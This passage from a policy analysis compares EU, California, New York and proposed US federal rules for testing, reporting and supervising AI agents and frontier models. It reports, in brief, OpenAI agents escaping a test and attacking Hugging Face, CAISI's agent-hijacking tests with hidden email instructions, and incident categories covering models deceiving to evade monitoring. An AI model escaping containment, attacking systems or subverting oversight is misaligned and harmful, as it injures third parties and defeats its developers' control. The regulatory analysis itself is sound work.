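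The recruitment agent raises similar difficulties. Its accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct ranking of 200 applicants. If the firm uses past hiring decisions as the standard, an agent that repeats an employer's old prejudices will score well, and it may also be perfectly consistent. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

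Article 15 of the Act does not define accuracy as the share of single answers that are correct, so the software firm could measure whole recruitment rounds instead. It could count a round as a failure if the agent wrongly excluded a qualified person or sent an email to the wrong candidate. Article 9 requires tests that suit the intended purpose, and Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics. An authority could use these provisions to reject a score based on isolated answers.

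I find this reply largely convincing as a reading of the law, but it leaves the choice of measure to the provider.

 

In most cases, nobody outside the firm checks the technical documentation before the system is sold, so the firm can pick a measure that makes its system look good without being challenged before sale.

### Self-assessment, registration and monitoring

The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before sale. For almost every use in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself through a procedure called internal control. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the technical file against Articles 9 to 15, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which EU law requires on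 many regulated products.

Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The 2026 amendments created a category of expertise for notified bodies that includes "Agentic AI". Notified bodies will assess few agents, because most providers of high-risk agents will assess their own systems, a procedure called internal control.

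The firm must also register the agent in an EU database. The public entry includes the agent's purpose and its instructions for use, which state its accuracy. A rejected candidate could look these up, but not the test reports or the rest of the technical file. A provider that relies on an Article 6(3) exemption must register too, and must document its reasoning before sale. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council shortened the entry for exempt systems and removed the summary of the provider's reasons. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists and researchers will find it harder to spot a doubtful exemption.

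Some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council would therefore need an assessment for the recruitment agent, but an ordinary private employer would not. The deployer describes how it will use the system, who could suffer harm, how people will supervise it and what happens if something goes wrong. It then notifies the authority of the results. The AI Office must develop a questionnaire template that will let deployers refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

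After the agent is sold, the provider must collect and analyse information about how it performs, including information from employers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully discriminates against women could qualify. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's draft reporting template for high-risk systems is separate from the one for systemic-risk models.

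A provider that lacks the required evidence can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For smaller firms, the lower of the two amounts applies in each case. Authorities can also order a provider to correct or withdraw its product.

### When drift becomes a substantial modification

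A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider assessed in advance and described in the technical file are not substantial modifications.

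The software firm can install a new model version in the recruitment agent without a new assessment if it planned for the update, described the limits of the change and tested it. If the firm replaces the model without such a plan and the new version ranks older applicants lower, the firm probably has to assess the agent again.

Behavioural drift is harder to classify. Suppose the agent remembers which candidates each employer interviewed and gradually starts to favour graduates of two universities, although nobody has installed an update or rewritten its instructions. The drift could still be a substantial modification if the agent no longer meets the requirements, because the definition does not require a deliberate change. The firm may not know that this has happened. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into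 later decisions.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The Act's text gives this claim considerable support. The provider must manage risks throughout the agent's life, keep its performance consistent and design logs that help to identify substantial modifications. A firm that cannot tell whether its agent has changed cannot show that the agent in use still behaves like the one that was assessed.

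The claim is probably too strong if "untraceable" means that the provider cannot explain why the behaviour changed, because the Act does not plainly require a causal explanation of every shift in a language model's behaviour. The software firm could run the same 500 test applications through the agent each month, compare the rankings, and suspend the agent if they changed by more than a set limit. It could also clear the agent's memory regularly or keep the model version fixed.

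The claim is sound if "untraceable" means that the provider cannot detect the change at all. The rules would then prohibit agents without adequate monitoring, but not every agent that adapts. Monitoring could still be expensive, because each employer's copy has its own memory and may change differently. Tests on the software firm's own copy would not detect these changes, so the firm needs access to its customers' copies or their logs.

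The word "currently" also needs qualifying, because the high-risk requirements do not yet apply as of December 2026. A provider with an untraceable agent is therefore not breaking them.

### Late standards and the delay to 2027 and 2028

Harmonised standards were supposed to turn these broad requirements into technical specifications, and a provider that followed them would be presumed to conform. Without these standards, a provider has to describe its own solution in the technical file and defend it if an authority objects.

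Nannini and colleagues reviewed the state of seven main draft standards in early 2026. The draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The other six, on risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity and two groups of trustworthiness requirements, had not reached that stage. The European standards bodies planned to skip a later step for six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

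The draft standards partly address agents. The risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and the cybersecurity draft identifies agents that can run any code they write as a risk. But The Future Society, a policy organisation where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

The Commission's classification guidelines were late as well. They were due on 2 February 2026, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* describes how the delay helped to speed the omnibus through. More than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The European Parliament and Council cited the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities when they postponed the rules:

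| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement also exempts more systems, because the rules don't apply to systems already on the market when they begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the software firm releases its recruitment agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but private employers' systems have no final deadline.

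This exemption could work badly for agents. Replacing an agent's model might well count as a significant design change, but gradual changes in its behavior caused by what it stores in memory probably would not, because the design stays the same. An agent could therefore behave very differently from the version released in 2027 and remain outside the rules. The exemption also gives firms a reason to release agents shortly before the deadline and to avoid later redesigns, including some that would make the agents safer.

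### Which authority supervises the agent

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. If the software firm builds its recruitment agent on another company's model, one of these authorities supervises the firm, while the AI Office supervises the model developer.

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office exclusive authority over providers whose agents are based on a model developed by the same company or another company in its group. If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent based on one of its own GPT models, for example, the AI Office would supervise both and receive any serious incident reports about the agent. The office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

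National authorities still supervise some agents even when the same company makes both the agent and its underlying model. These exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities or financial institutions.

For systems within its authority, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises in the EU, and order a company to give access to the system or preserve data. It can also fine a company and, if the company refuses to cooperate, add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

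An employer that uses OpenAI's agent would still answer to its national authority, because the AI Office's exclusive powers cover a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If the authority finds that the agent ranks disabled applicants lower at several companies, it can act against the employers but must ask the AI Office to deal with the provider. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the agent could go on ranking applicants elsewhere in the meantime.

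## California and New York: published safety frameworks and incident reports

California and New York require large AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, a practice that was previously voluntary. The state can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its framework or makes false statements about it. Because the frameworks are public, anyone can compare a developer's promises with its conduct. The EU's Code of Practice also relies on developers' own frameworks, but developers send them to officials.

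Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will test each new model's hacking ability before release. If the developer skips the test, it breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A competitor that made no such promise can release a similar model without the test.

### Which developers must comply

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with text close to California's law.

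Each law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but New York's penalty clause mentions only large developers, and O'Melveny, a law firm, describes California's penalties the same way. Smaller developers also don't have to publish a safety framework, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models without publishing one.

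### What the framework must contain

The frameworks cover only catastrophic risk. Both states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

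Under the New York text, a large developer must describe in detail how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights (the model's parameters) from theft or tampering
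- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model getting around oversight
- draws on recognised standards, and keeps the framework up to date.

The developer must also explain the internal governance that puts all this into practice. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification for the change.

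Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally describe and justify what they removed, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike the EU's Code, the RAISE Act does not require developers to send their frameworks to officials, but it lets the state consider adding that requirement.

### Reports on new models and on internal use

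A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

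The developer has some control over when it must produce a new report, because it describes in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial.

Developers don't need to publish a transparency report for models that only their own staff use, but large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is probably the most useful duty for regulating agents, since a developer can put its newest model to work on its own code and research long before customers see it. The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that made no assessment during a given period would have nothing to summarise, although it might then be breaking its own framework.

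A ban on false statements applies to all these documents. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

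### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers in either state must report four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

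Under the first heading of reportable incidents in California's law, a developer has to report the theft of a leading model's weights only if somebody is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes this approach to hacking as "no harm, no need to report". The EU's Code requires signatories to report such a theft within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

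The laws differ more in their deadlines and administration than in their definitions:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
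| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. It cannot delay the deadline just by postponing a formal finding.

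The disclosure statement names the developer's main owners and its contacts for official inquiries. A levy on large developers funds the new office. A developer that operates without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a large company.

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records laws. The public will instead get anonymised annual reports, starting in January 2028 in New York and, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), in January 2027 in California. California also protects employees who report dangers, while New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

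### No set test, pass mark or outside audit

Neither statute requires a model to take a particular test or reach a particular score, and neither requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and report how much they were involved in assessing a given model. It can meet the reporting duty by stating that they were not involved, unless it promised outside assessment in its framework.

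The 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act did not add any of these requirements. It allows New York's new office to consider further reporting and publication rules. Such rules could produce better evidence, but this power does not clearly let the office limit what a model may do. The act also does not expressly authorize the office to test a model or inspect a developer's premises.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Illinois has since followed the SB 53 approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out such laws.

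In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The company asked that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

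### Alleged breaches and the attorney general's response

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had breached its own safety policy by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, saying that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the model's safety report had clarified it (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

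This dispute shows a weakness in the mechanism. The developer writes the rule and is the first to interpret it, so loose wording gives it a ready defence.

A later accusation against OpenAI concerns a more clearly worded commitment. In May 2026, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations.

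OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber capability. It says the newer document explains how its existing practices fit regulatory requirements.

This defence could work for cyberattacks, which the older policy covers. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment of that risk. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it seems to have left out results that a large developer must summarise in its transparency report. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading of its own document.

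In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena to OpenAI over its agents' attacks and said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The company had allegedly answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

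The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A breach of another statute can support an unfair competition claim, so that claim could still rest partly on a violation of SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 targets. But the Attorney General had to subpoena the details. A state emergency official had said that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

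### Changes that developers do not announce

A duty to follow a framework is worth less if the developer can quietly loosen it first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often readers can learn about such changes from developers' own accounts of their revisions.

Zhu collected the public versions of safety frameworks from the twelve developers that published a framework after the Seoul summit. Seven of these developers had published at least two versions. Zhu tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Zhu classified a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act, or the consequence of a test result.

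Zhu classified each material change as announced, partially announced or silent, based on whether a reader would know about it from the developer's changelog or announcement. Suppose a developer cuts its tests from four a year to one. The change is announced if the developer writes in the changelog that it will test less often, partially announced if it writes only that the testing section has changed, and silent if it doesn't mention testing.

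xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 36%, partly announced 34% and left 30% silent. Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines the last two groups.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Developers did not fully announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. It replaced this with a reference to "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

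Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% one because the models mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes were silent, but often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial. Zhu also warns that a silent change does not prove an intention to hide it, because the staff who write a changelog may describe only the changes they care about.

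It is too early to judge SB 53 from these numbers. The combined rate was 60% for revisions before the law took effect and 67% afterwards, but this compares only three revisions with five. Some of the documents may also not be the ones that legally bind the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a compliance framework separate from their better-known safety policy. Anthropic has published a changelog for four versions of its compliance framework but withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check what changed.

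Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a justification for revisions, but a developer can write a long one without listing the promises it dropped. A marked-up copy of the framework would take little work to produce. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes.

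### How the duties reach an agent

In the refund example, only the AI developer could have duties under either law. Firms that only use, host or build on another company's model are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Tuning the model is unlikely to change this, because New York's definition depends on the computing power the firm itself has used or intends to use. Neither law would require the software firm or the shop to publish a test, keep a log or tell the state that the agent had paid the same fraudster forty times.

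Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expect the law to affect most businesses indirectly, through the checks they make on vendors. A cautious shop could read the developer's transparency report before buying, but that report covers catastrophic risks and would contain little about wrongful refunds.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers some harms that agents could cause, including cyberattacks and thefts that a model carries out without meaningful oversight, and evasion of human control. A developer that tested only written answers would struggle to show that it had assessed these risks seriously. But the definition sets a high threshold for harm. If an agent escaped control and stole $20 million, the loss would be far below the $1 billion line, and the theft would not count as a loss-of-control incident unless it also caused death or injury.

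The laws also cover changes after release poorly. A developer must publish a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so it could give its agent a payment tool or a longer memory and argue that the model was the same. By contrast, the EU's Code treats new tools as a possible reason to update a report.

When another firm built the agent, the model's developer may not hear about an incident. New York will also let the public submit reports, so a shop or a customer could alert the state. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

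### Whether disclosure is enough

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a response to a dilemma about evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. A disclosure law lets developers use their technical knowledge to design safeguards while the state gathers evidence for later rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), written by two of the same researchers soon after the law passed, made a similar case and called the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

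The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers somewhat supports this argument. A small nonprofit could identify the missing tiers by comparing a public framework with public system cards, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had sent the framework only to a regulator.

The main objection to requiring publication is that published claims may be false. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which supplied the "trust but verify" idea behind SB 53, said transparency alone is insufficient and cited tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) uses that passage to argue against copying the law nationally, an issue tied to proposals in Congress to override state AI laws. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence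 Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten governance principles and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely.

The objection is persuasive because the two laws rely much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Officials receive summaries, not the full evaluation results that go to the EU's AI Office. The penalties are also light. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for the leading developers, though penalties for repeated violations could add up.

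The laws also give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because breaking a precise commitment can lead to a penalty and a vague one is hard to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the legal minimum to Fortune as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A careful developer that makes precise commitments may therefore take on more legal risk than a careless one. Requiring every framework to include minimum commitments would reduce this effect, as would requiring developers to let an outside assessor check the results.

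Singer and colleagues also regard SB 53 as a first step, and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the state gets enough information about serious incidents. The state could start by defining an incident to include every escape from a test environment and every theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. If developers had to report all of these, officials would learn about failures while they were still small.

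## Federal testing in the United States and the bills before Congress

No federal statute requires a developer to show how a large language model or an agent behaves. The federal government tests models only when developers agree, and every proposal to make testing or disclosure compulsory is still a bill or a draft. A developer can refuse federal testing and still release its model, although large developers must publish a safety framework under California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act.

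### Voluntary testing at the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving its staff access to major new models before and after release. The staff report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. CAISI cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

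Some of the institute's most useful work concerns agents. In January 2025 it published tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The best attack from a public test suite worked on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. The testers then wrote new attacks for that agent, the best of which worked 81% of the time. A developer that reported only the 11% figure would have reported it accurately but greatly understated how vulnerable the agent was.

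Later that year CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing works well when the developer wants to know about a problem and can fix it easily, but it gives officials no way to require a repair that would delay a profitable product.

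Federal standards for agents are also voluntary. In February 2026 CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote secure agents that can work with one another.

### The administration's arrangements in 2026

During 2026 the executive branch "reversed course toward pre-release evaluation" of models, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the White House issued an executive order on AI security shortly before Congress received its main proposal in June. An executive order can tell federal agencies to offer or organise tests, but it cannot require a private developer to take part unless a statute already gives the government that power.

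On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. The accord could produce more outside evidence than most of these companies had offered before, but it is not a statute, so no regulator could fine a company just for skipping its audit. The Federal Trade Commission might act if the company had deceived its customers about the audit.

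Developers also still decide whether to hold back a model. The day before the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, but releasing it would not have broken any federal testing rule.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It takes much of its text from the state laws and adds mandatory outside audits and a power to stop a model in an emergency.

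A developer's duties would depend on its size, and each group would also have the duties of the groups above it in this table:

| Group | Who is in it | Main evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A public safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, and summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
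| Very large frontier developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test would cover some well-funded start-ups that the state laws do not, because those laws require revenue above $500 million. A company with almost no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and audit duties, however much it spent. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

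#### Who would judge the evidence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This would address a weakness of SB 53, under which a developer can lower its legal risk by promising very little.

The yearly auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The licensed verifier would go further and judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. If new information or a change in the model undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to report that.

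The bill sets no fixed test or pass mark. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods in its licence application, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. They must assess safeguards against an unusual standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. A developer that predicted enormous medical benefits could therefore defend a larger risk than a competitor that predicted smaller benefits. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so two competent verifiers might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

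Verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, an injured person could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Firms might refuse to act as verifiers without this immunity, but it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless assessment.

#### When the government could stop a model

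Developers would not need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had been issued, except on constitutional claims. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model too. If an order suspended the model inside the refund agent, the agent would have to stop or switch to another model.

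This power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. A Secretary could argue that a model able to help with a biological weapon presents such a risk as soon as it exists, before anyone tries to misuse it. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean harm is close. But the bill would also bar every federal official, including the president, from limiting a model on these grounds by any other route.

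Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum for most other breaches would be $1 million per violation, again counted daily, so a developer that delivered its audit 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring cases themselves.

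#### What it would mean for agents

Several of the bill's definitions fit AI agents, although it does not mention them. Like the state laws, it treats large cyberattacks and thefts by a model acting without meaningful human oversight as catastrophic risks. Under the bill, a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as an added feature, is a substantial modification if it calls for a new risk assessment. Giving a model control of a payment service might meet that test. The Under Secretary would write the criteria, whereas under the state laws the developer describes its own.

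The bill's incident-reporting rules are stronger for agents than the states' rules. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which a California official placed below SB 53's threshold. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that an agent which exceeded its instructions for an hour was never out of control. After that attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

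Firms that only build on or use someone else's model would have no new duties. For example, the software firm and the shop behind the refund agent would not have to test it, keep logs or report wrong payments.

#### Support and criticism

Cosponsor Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supports the bill because it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Fathom, which campaigns for independent AI verification, argues that the gap between what models can do and people's ability to check them is widening as models begin to act autonomously. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation concerned with AI auditing, had doubts about the sponsors' earlier draft. Purser praised the new bill's auditing provisions and its narrower effect on state laws in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, but asked for further changes.

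The strongest argument for the bill is that it would require large developers to undergo an audit, whereas SB 53 lets a developer report that no outsider assessed its model. The bill's weak point is that a shortage of qualified verifiers could delay the most important evidence for years, because a very large developer's duty to hire one would begin a year after the government licensed the first verifier with room for a client.

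### The other proposals

The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also write CAISI into statute, with a director who oversees evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors. CAISI currently exists at the executive branch's discretion, so a statute would make it harder for a later administration to close.

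The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. A safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another House bill, introduced on 25 June, focuses on one kind of evidence and would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

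In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. It would place a duty of care on AI developers, requiring them to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. Unlike a reporting law, a duty of care does not require a developer to file a particular test in advance. After an injury, however, the developer has to show that it acted reasonably, and its test results and logs become part of its defence. The duty could cover harms far below a billion dollars, such as those caused by dangerous medical advice. But a regulator would learn little before the harm occurred, and a duty of care does not by itself allow anyone to block a release.

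Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Requiring a court's agreement would protect developers from an official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons, but it would also delay the government's response if an agent were already attacking other computers. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act before the courts are involved.

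### Which proposals would override state laws

Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Preemption is the most contested part of these proposals because the states have the only binding rules on frontier models.

The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that this would override a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data. DLA Piper concluded that the draft could also displace three states' frontier AI laws.

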